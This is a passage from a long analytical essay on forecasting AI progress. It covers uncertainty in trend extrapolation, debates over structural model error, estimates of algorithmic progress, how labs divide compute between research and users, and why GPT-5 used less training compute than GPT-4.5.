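At the last reading, errors in slope and curvature matter about equally. Six years later, one standard error of slope shifts the forecast by 0.85 doublings, or a factor of 1.8. One standard error of curvature shifts it by 4.2 doublings, or a factor of 18. This happens even though the curvature has the smaller standard error in these units, because an error in curvature is multiplied by 9² − 4 = 77 and an error in slope only by 9. (The curve isn't a sloppy model in the strict sense. White and colleagues note that fits of this simple type often aren't. But the condition about the forecast applies to it all the same.)

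A curvature of one standard error would be easy to miss, because with so much noise a straight line would fit the seven readings about as well as the true curve. If progress ran at one doubling a year in the middle of the record, that curvature would raise the rate to 1.3 doublings a year by the end and 2.0 six years after that.

If a forecaster assumes a straight line, the standard error of the six-year forecast would be 0.87 doublings. Including curvature raises it to 4.3. The straight-line forecast appears five times as precise because the forecaster has assumed that the curvature is exactly zero, which we can't confirm from the data. Plain trend extrapolation relies on this assumption, while the AI Futures Model has a parameter for curvature.

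Even so, the straight line is often the better choice. Estimating curvature from seven noisy readings typically adds an error of 4.2 doublings, while leaving it out adds an error of 77 times the true curvature. The straight line therefore has the smaller expected squared error when the true curvature is below 0.055, meaning growth speeds up or slows down by less than 0.11 doublings a year each year. Even when a simple model is the most accurate one available, its error bars can be much too narrow.

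Evidence other than the record of past progress can narrow the range of a forecast. Spending plans or limits on chip production, for example, might give a forecaster good reason to think that the growth rate changes by no more than 0.02 doublings per year each year. In that case, the change can't shift the six-year forecast by more than about 0.8 doublings. Such evidence can be more useful than a more exact measurement of past progress.

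### When better estimates make predictions worse

One possible remedy is to collect data that pins down the sloppy combinations. Other researchers proposed this for the 48-parameter cell model and picked five experiments, out of more than 160,000 candidates, that together should determine every parameter to within 10%.

White and colleagues tested the plan in a simulation. They used a more detailed model with 70 parameters in place of a real cell. This model replaced a standard shortcut formula for enzyme reactions with the two-step process that the formula approximates. They chose conditions in which the shortcut should be wrong by no more than 10% for any single reaction. Then they generated 7,000 data points for the five experiments and fitted the 48-parameter model to them.

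The model couldn't fit the data. Noise alone would have produced a total squared error of about 7,000, but the best fit never got below 96,000. The parameter estimates were still much more precise than before. Some had been uncertain by a factor of a million, and the uncertainties were now perhaps 40%. But the model's prediction errors now covered almost the whole range of possible results, so it could no longer make useful predictions.

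White and colleagues found the same problem with real experiments on how mouse gut cells recover from radiation. A six-parameter model fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well. It also reproduced an odd feature of the data, that cell survival depended on whether a large dose of radiation came before or after a small one. They then added 16 experiments, chosen largely to pin down the parameters. The estimated error from the model's equations rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise, and the model no longer predicted the effect of dose order.

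The new experiments revealed both the model's hidden parameters and mechanisms that the model left out. Fitting the model then distorted its parameters to compensate for the missing mechanisms. With only two cases, one of them a simulation, this shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

A straight-line forecast can have a similar problem. Suppose the growth rate, measured in doublings a year, rises by 0.03 each year, and a forecaster fits a straight line to past readings with the same noise as before.

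| Length of record | Standard error of the six-year forecast | Actual shortfall due to missing curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.87 doublings | 1.2 doublings |
| 21 years | 0.31 doublings | 3.3 doublings |

With more data, the forecaster estimates the slope more precisely, but that slope is an average over a longer period that includes slower progress. The forecast therefore becomes less accurate while its stated uncertainty shrinks.

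The longer record does make the mistake easier to find, since the curvature is now about 4.5 times its standard error. If the forecaster notices the curvature and adds the missing term, the standard error of the forecast is 0.8 doublings, compared with 4.3 for a curved fit to seven years. More data therefore help if the forecaster checks whether the model still fits and changes the equation when it doesn't. White and colleagues also mention choosing measurements that depend on the same combinations of parameters as the prediction, instead of trying to determine every parameter.

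### Small errors in the equations

The mouse experiments suggest that a model with well-determined parameters can still fail because of mechanisms it leaves out. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that in many systems a tiny structural error can ruin a forecast.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, compare this problem with the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in a chaotic system's starting conditions grow into large differences in the outcome. A forecaster with the right equations can still give useful probabilities by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Frigg and colleagues argue that this doesn't work if the equations are slightly wrong, a problem they call the hawkmoth effect.

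Frigg and colleagues use the example of a population of fish in a pond. If r is the population as a fraction of the maximum, the forecaster's model gives the next generation as 4r(1 − r). The true law adds a small term that changes the result for one generation by at most 0.005. They ran both laws from 1,024 nearby starting points. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four generations, but hardly at all after eight. When they repeated this for 2,048 randomly chosen starting conditions, the model's probabilities after eight generations agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

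Even the four-generation forecasts were not good enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos that each started with £1 million and used the model to set their odds. The gamblers followed simple rules and had no information beyond what the casinos had. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is widespread. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Mathematicians have shown that many systems with more than two variables lack this property. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, meaning one whose outputs aren't proportional to its inputs, should have to show that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have no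 rigorous proof that probability forecasts go wrong in general.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) accepts that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy, for example, a European weather model predicted that the storm would hit New York, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. But the paper denies that anyone has shown such sensitivity to be normal.

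Nabergall and colleagues mainly object that a lack of structural stability doesn't indicate the size or speed of errors. A system lacks it if even one of the many models close to it behaves differently, and that difference may be too small to matter for prediction. They point out that astronomers predict the solar system's movements very well, although it isn't structurally stable. They also consider the fish example atypical. In that example, two laws count as close if they give similar results after one step, and they prove that a modeller can make any change to a law pass this test by scaling the change down. Only some of the resulting laws will produce very different forecasts, so they recommend judging each model on its own evidence.

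Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that the criticisms fail. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides agree structural error can be a serious problem in some cases and disagree mainly about how widespread the problem is. Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger case on that question, because a general warning about nonlinear models needs more support than one example and theorems that don't measure forecast error.

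The dispute matters less for models of steady growth, because their errors accumulate much more slowly. If a forecaster overestimates the growth of effective compute by 0.05 powers of ten a year, the forecast is too high by 0.4 powers of ten after eight years, or a factor of 2.5. If the accumulated error also doubled every year, as small errors do on average in the fish model, it would reach almost 13 powers of ten. The error from leaving out a trend's curvature grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than in the first case but slower than in the second.

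Frigg and colleagues note that two quantities that change continuously can't produce chaos. The fish population can be chaotic even though it is a single quantity, because it jumps from one generation to the next. More elaborate models of AI progress track more than two quantities, so this result doesn't rule out chaos in them. But these models usually describe smooth growth, without the repeated rises and falls that make the fish population hard to predict.

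Lam argues that a structural error that makes a model's behaviour differ in kind from the real system's may make its projections unreliable, even if errors don't grow as they do in chaotic systems. In AI forecasting, the most important such difference is whether growth continues steadily, levels off or becomes self-sustaining.

Running a model many times with different parameter values, as Epoch AI did with its 2023 model, captures uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations, so the results leave out any outcome the equations rule out. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that people make more robust decisions when they rely on their best estimate of real-world quantities instead of the optimum within an imperfect model. For the straight-line forecast from seven readings, that means adding a judgement about curvature to the calculated standard error of 0.87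 doublings. If the forecaster thinks the growth rate could plausibly rise or fall by about 0.05 doublings per year each year, the standard error of the six-year forecast rises to about 2.1 doublings.

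## Algorithmic progress as a single multiplier

Forecasters can count chips and dollars, but they have to infer the quality of training methods from the part of AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way, from the output that labour and capital don't explain, and call the result a residual.

Most coarse models express this residual as a single multiplier and apply it to training runs of every size. The multiplier summarizes past progress at the leading labs well, but it becomes unreliable when a forecast separates better methods from the growth in compute that accompanied them.

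### Measuring the residual

The usual model is

capability = f(A × T)

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and f is some rising function, so capability depends only on effective compute.

One way to estimate A starts from a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 38 sets of test questions and assumed that

index = k × ln(T) + b

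where k measures how much compute helps and b covers everything else. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data at different sizes, so that mainly compute differed. Three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, gave an average k of 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln(T) from the scores of leading models and found that the remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. Raising the index that much through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute. Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6x a year.

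The result is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a rate of 4x a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

An earlier method fits everything at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by how well each one predicted text. They started from a scaling law for a model with N parameters (its adjustable values) and an amount D of training data. Then they let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year:

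error = p / (N × e^(mt))^α + q / (D × e^(nt))^β

Here t is the time in years, m and n are the yearly rates of improvement, and the fit determines the other constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(m+n) a year. In the preferred fit, the required compute halves every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), so effective compute grows 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

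Both residuals include more than algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues noted in 2024 that their method can't distinguish better use of data from better data. They also had trouble separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because the two improved together. If a fit underestimates the effect of compute, the residual comes out too large.

### What the product assumes

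Multiplying A by T implies that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, better methods then shift the curve to the left without changing its shape. Multiplying separate improvements together, as is usual, also assumes that they don't interfere with each other, so that a 2x saving and a 3x saving make a 6x saving.

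Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. This lets them set the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms equal to its elasticity with respect to compute, which researchers can measure by training models of different sizes. Forecasters can then use those measurements to estimate the effect of better algorithms too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the two elasticities can differ if the savings depend on scale, and the measurements would then apply only to compute.

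A small difference in scaling exponents can make the compute saved by a new method depend on the size of the training run. As an invented example, suppose the error that training can remove is proportional to T^(−0.05) under an old method and T^(−0.06) under a new one, where T is training compute, and the two perform equally at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Since 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2, the old method needs (T / 10¹⁸)^0.2 times as much compute to match a new-method run of size T.

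| Size of run, in FLOP | Extra compute the old method needs to match a new-method run of this size | Saving when the new method repeats an old-method run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1x | 1x |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5x | 2.2x |
| 10²² | 6.3x | 4.6x |
| 10²⁴ | 16x | 10x |

The middle column is for a leading developer who wants to know how much the new method adds to its next run. The last column is for a developer who is catching up and wants to repeat an existing result cheaply. If A were a true multiplier, every figure in the table would be the same.

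If compute grows 4.2x a year, the figure in the middle column grows 1.33x a year, even if neither method improves. A forecaster who compares each year's largest model with the old method would record 33% algorithmic progress a year, but would record none if they compared it with the new method.

Small tests can also mislead researchers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new method performs only as well as the old one would with 40% of the compute, so a lab that tried it only at that size would reject it.

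### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in real methods. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system with an older version. Their test system was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Most language models have used this type of network since its introduction in 2017. For each change, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same prediction error.

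| Newer version | Older version | What the part does | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each attention step | RMSNorm after it | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms values within each layer | 1.17x |
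| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | Keeps values in range, with a simpler formula | 1.09x |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Changes the size of adjustments during training | under 1.05x |

When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back into the network at once, it needed 1.33x as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 3.55x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing parts one at a time therefore overstates how much each contributed.

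They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017 that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. At this small size, all the changes together made training 7.9x more efficient. Published estimates for changes they didn't test are about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, up to 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76x. In 2024, Ho and colleagues calculated that nine years of progress at their estimated rate would come to about 22,000x.

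### Transformers against LSTMs

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained each type of network at many sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and each type had its own tuning of the learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments are during training. The researchers then fitted

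error − 1.9 = constant × T^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A "retro" Transformer with four parts from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later improvements had changed the slope very little. The choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference to it.

Most of the innovations therefore behave roughly as the product form assumes, but the switch to Transformers doesn't. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs was 7.9x at a fairly high error level and 29x at a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives an advantage of about 77x. With these exponents, the advantage grows about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

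Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on network size. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that size and data should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the later advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. Nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier advice, so these are estimates of what the change could have contributed.

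At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, their reconstruction of the total gain since LSTMs has three components:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better division between size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All innovations that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
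| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together save only about 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) would have given.

One switch of architecture accounts for almost three quarters of the total, so the total is unlikely to grow smoothly. Estimates by Ho and colleagues from 2024 partly fit this. When they let the rate of progress change once, at the start of 2017, it was much faster afterwards than before, but the other years they tried made little difference. They therefore found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up overall, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

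### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments were small. The largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large, so the 352x figure depends on the curves staying straight over almost five more powers of ten in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, inside the range they had measured, the total gain varied from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the constant in the formula fixed instead, the gain varied from 17x to 2.16 million. The first calculation is the fairer test, because the second also moves the curves away from the measurements. In each case, the two changes that depend on scale still supplied most of the gain.

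A 25% change is much larger than the statistical error in the exponents, which is 0.001 at most. Tuning is the bigger worry, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might improve the results of large LSTMs. Something similar has already happened with SGD. Researchers long considered it much worse than Adam (the method on which AdamW is based) for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

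Earlier evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, but other studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser barely affects the scaling exponent. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the size of that advantage in 2023 is very uncertain.

### Why the historical record looked different

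In 2024, Ho and colleagues considered letting the exponents change over time, but left this out of their main model because doing so didn't improve the fit. They compared many versions of the model by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest.

| Version of the model | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| Methods improve by a constant multiplier (preferred) | 0.049 |
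| Constant multiplier, and exponents change over time | 0.049 |
| Constant multiplier, and Transformers have their own exponents | 0.050 |
| Only the exponents change over time | 0.063 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |

Letting only the exponents change was no better than assuming no progress. When the model allowed both kinds of progress, the multiplier accounted for nearly all of it. The third row is the most direct evidence against Gundlach and colleagues. If Transformers have a much steeper slope, giving them different exponents should have helped.

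But historical data are poorly suited to this question, because compute grew steadily while new methods arrived. A saving that increases with compute therefore looks much like one that increases with time. The data were also noisy, and few of the models dated from before 2017. Experiments that vary method and compute separately can distinguish the two much better. In 2025, Ho and colleagues wrote that they still didn't have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale.

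The equation also affects how much progress is attributed to the Transformer. In a separate calculation, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues assumed that Transformers reduce the error by the same percentage at every size. The resulting compute saving hardly grew with scale, from 6.6x at 10²² FLOP to 7.2x at 10²⁵. At 7.2x, the Transformer accounts for about 20% of all algorithmic progress, measured in powers of ten, compared with 72% in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

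The two studies differ less on the total. The historical trend gives 22,000x, which is 6.5 times the 3,360x from adding up innovations and within the range of the narrower sensitivity test. Ho and colleagues were cautious about their own figure too. They hadn't directly observed even a 10,000x gain in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models.

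### The published rates

Cunningham and colleagues list two further estimates that cover all of model development, not just the initial training on text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate the rate at 3.5x a year, and Ho (2026) at 10x.

| Estimate | Rate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Initial training, 2012–2023, added up from separate innovations |
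| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | Initial training, 2012–2023, from text prediction |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5x | Whole process |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, with k from all models | 2.7x or 3.5x | Capability index |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, with k from model families | 6x (range 1x to 50x) | Capability index |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | about 10x (range 2x to 400x) | Compute needed to repeat a capability |
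| Ho, 2026 | 10x | Whole process |

Some of the estimates cover only initial training, so they leave out later steps such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning alone was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. A capability index includes this kind of improvement, but the older measures of text prediction don't.

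Estimates from the same index differ because of k. When Ho and colleagues calculated k from all their models instead of from single model families, it rose from 0.168 to 0.22. Later models usually had both more compute and better methods, so this calculation attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The estimates of 2.7x, from the most capable models of each period, and 3.5x, from the most efficient ones, are therefore likely to be too low. The estimate from single families avoids this problem but relies on only three families.

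Part of the difference comes from how many years the gain is spread over. Gundlach and colleagues spread 3,360x over eleven years, which gives 2.1x a year. Over nine years, the span Ho and colleagues used for their 22,000x, the same gain would be 2.5x a year.

The highest rates in the table come from measuring catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Ho and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability and, in each band, tracked the later models that matched the earliest one with less and less compute. The ten bands gave rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

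They consider this method unreliable because each band contains few models, and short gaps between releases can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, in a year.

A catch-up rate can also be high for reasons that don't help the leading developer. The first model to reach a capability may have been wasteful, and the rate compares it with only the most efficient of its successors. Followers may also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Once somebody has paid for the larger model, distillation lowers the cost of copying its capabilities, but it doesn't lower the cost of the next advance by as much. Using a catch-up rate to forecast the frontier would therefore probably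 overestimate the speed of progress.

### Which forecasts survive

A simple alternative to the product form is

capability = f(A × T^(1 + c))

where T is measured relative to the size at which the old and new methods perform equally. Improvements that save the same proportion at every size raise A, and those that work better at large sizes raise c. For Transformers compared with LSTMs, c is 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. A higher c brings little benefit to a developer who doesn't have the compute to use it.

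If compute continues to grow as before, a forecaster usually doesn't need to know how much of the progress came through A and how much through c, because the historical rate already includes the savings from larger runs. The split matters once compute growth slows, because those savings continue only as long as runs keep getting larger.

Suppose reaching the target takes a millionfold (six powers of ten) increase in effective compute, and compute has been growing 4.2x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year. In the last column, half of the algorithmic progress, measured in powers of ten, scales with the growth of compute.

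| Future growth of compute | Years to target, if algorithms always improve 3x a year | Years to target, if half of their progress depends on growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2x a year | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2x a year | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| None | 12.6 | 25 |

The figure of one half is invented, but it isn't extreme. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the 20x gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is 37% of the total gain, measured in powers of ten. Developers obtained the other 63% only by training larger models. The study stops in 2023, and later methods may depend on scale more or less than these did. A shortage of compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers may not notice that a method works well at large sizes until they have enough compute to try it there. The likelihood of a compute slowdown depends on chips, power and money.

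Forecasts about small developers are also error-prone. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the new method multiplies effective compute by 16 for a leader that trains at 10²⁴ FLOP and by 2.5 for a follower at 10²⁰. Applying the leader's figure to the follower would overstate the follower's effective compute by a factor of 6.3, or 1.7 years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Distillation and published methods speed up small developers, so they may advance faster or slower than the single rate implies. Forecasts that compare developers with similar amounts of compute avoid most of this problem.

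The best way to check in advance is to measure the savings at several amounts of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues list such measurements among the data they would like to have. If a new method saves 2x at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, a forecaster can reasonably treat it as a single multiplier over that range. If the saving rises from 2x to 4x to 8x, the forecaster also has to specify how much compute the developer will have.

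## Compute and data as totals whose make-up changes

How much compute a developer has depends on what the forecaster counts. An AI lab's chips do at least five kinds of work:

- Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever worked. It is now a large part of post-training, the stage after pretraining.
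- Experiments test ideas, usually in smaller training runs, before the lab commits to a large one.
- Inference for users runs finished models for customers.
- Inference for research runs models that write code and do other work inside the lab.

In most coarse models, "training compute" means only the first two, and only for the final run that produces a released model. That number can serve as a proxy for the rest as long as the proportions stay the same, but they have changed a lot since 2024.

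### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to experiments comes from these figures, but the 90% also includes basic research, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

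The estimate is rough. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million, and Epoch's ranges for its chips, running time and rental price give $130 million if all three are low and $1.2 billion if all three are high. The $5 billion depends on a guess that OpenAI spreads its research compute costs over two years. If it spreads them over four, the total is $7 billion and the share of final runs falls from about 10% to 7%.

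Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 22.6% of this spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

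The split of compute between research and users is changing quickly, and in different directions at different companies. The OpenAI figures for 2025 in the table combine reported spending of $16 billion with the roughly even split in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates the cost of free access to Anthropic's model, Claude.

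| Company and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

OpenAI's total spending grew 2.4x, but its R&D spending grew only 1.6x while its inference spending grew 4.4x. Anthropic's total spending grew 3.8x and its R&D spending about 4.9x. A forecaster who used total spending to track research would have overestimated research growth at OpenAI and underestimated it at Anthropic.

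Computing capacity has grown faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

Outsiders can't divide these totals much further. Anthropic's filing combines training, experiments and the internal use of Claude, and the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. So they can't tell how much goes to RL or to AI models doing research, the two parts that seem to have grown fastest. Denain and Wu had hoped stock market listings would bring better data. METR assessed AI's contribution to research at Anthropic in October 2026, but according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found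 most informative. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety.

### GPT-5 and the missing training compute

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of its GPT models. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so GPT-5 would have needed another tenfold increase. With training compute growing 4.2x a year, that increase would take 1.6 years, so a forecaster would have expected the next full generation around autumn 2026.

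OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet performed better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

Epoch attributes this to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training by training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets the same result from $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies between tests.

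OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors.

Someone who tracked only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5. Epoch gives no figure, but suppose GPT-5 used half as much. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year multiplies effective compute by 1.7 over the half-year between the releases, so effective compute would still have fallen to 0.87 of its previous level. The forecast would have been wrong because developers had found a cheaper way to improve models, not because pretraining had stopped improving performance. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from its extra pretraining, and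 found that it gained at least that much.

Tracking all R&D compute, not just training compute, would have partly helped. Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, which would have given a forecaster no reason to expect a step backwards. But if chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year, that spending implies compute growth of 2.3x, well below the 4.2x trend in training compute, so the forecaster would have expected slower progress. Predicting GPT-5 required knowing how much more a dollar of post-training improved the model than a dollar of pretraining, which can't be worked out from a total.

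The omission matters less for long forecasts. A tenfold saving equals 1.6 years of growth in effective compute at 4.2x a year, and an estimate of algorithmic progress that covers post-training already includes gains of this kind. A long-range forecaster shouldn't treat the burst as a new trend. Epoch cites one estimate that RL compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if pretraining stays at 100 units and post-training starts at 1, the total rises from 101 to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after twelve. Post-training barely affects the total at first, but by the eighth month it makes up half. After that, it can grow only as fast as the lab's whole budget, which is why Epoch wrote in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year.

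For the same reason, Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders will have trouble checking this, because Epoch has limited data on the training compute of leading closed models released after early 2025.

Other models besides GPT-5 also departed from the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew 5x a year, or 56-fold over that period. Some of the largest runs produced models that weren't clearly the best. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether "training compute" means the compute used in the largest run or in the run that produced the best model.

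### Data as a total

The problem is worse for data, which has no natural unit. Developers count pretraining data in tokens, which are short pieces of text, but a trillion tokens of textbooks may teach a model more than a trillion of advertising. RL also depends on training environments, which are tasks whose results can be checked, such as programming problems with automatic tests. A thousand good environments may improve a model more than a lot of extra text would, yet they hardly change the token count.

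How much pretraining a given amount of post-training can replace also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, suggests in *Straight lines on graphs* that progress in pretraining improves performance on all kinds of tasks, while post-training improves it on the kinds that developers target. Training environments are expensive to build, and skills learned in one don't transfer perfectly to others. More programming environments might therefore make a forecast of coding ability come true early without changing when a forecast for office work does.

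Synthetic data, which AI models generate, also makes data harder to separate from compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute to train a large model, 5 to have it write training text, and 10 to train a small model on that text. The small model's training compute could be counted as 10, 15 or 115 units, and Epoch treats the choice as an open question. The answer is even less clear when the large model belongs to another company. Anthropic, for example, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train MiniMax's models. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company eventually uses 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data, the same share as for training runs.

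Most coarse forecasting models leave out data as a separate input, so the residual they call algorithmic progress includes its effect. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite a 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods work like more data. If so, AI models can keep improving even when developers run out of new text.

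Algorithmic progress can keep effective data growing after the supply of tokens stops growing, but at a slower rate. Under the usual advice to grow model size and data equally, compute growth of 4.2x a year requires 2.05x as many tokens each year. If all of the 2.7x yearly progress that Ho and colleagues estimated works like additional data, effective data grows 5.5x a year. If the supply of tokens then stops growing, effective data still grows 2.7x a year, about 40% slower when measured in orders of magnitude. Larger models and synthetic data can make up for some of the difference.

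Forecasts can therefore reasonably leave data out as long as developers can still obtain more of it in step with their compute. To predict a shortage, a forecaster would need to know how much labs spend on data and whether the price of a useful RL environment is rising. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of R&D spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns. Epoch names high-quality pretraining data and RL environments as possible limits on the growth of training compute.

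### Why compute growth may slow

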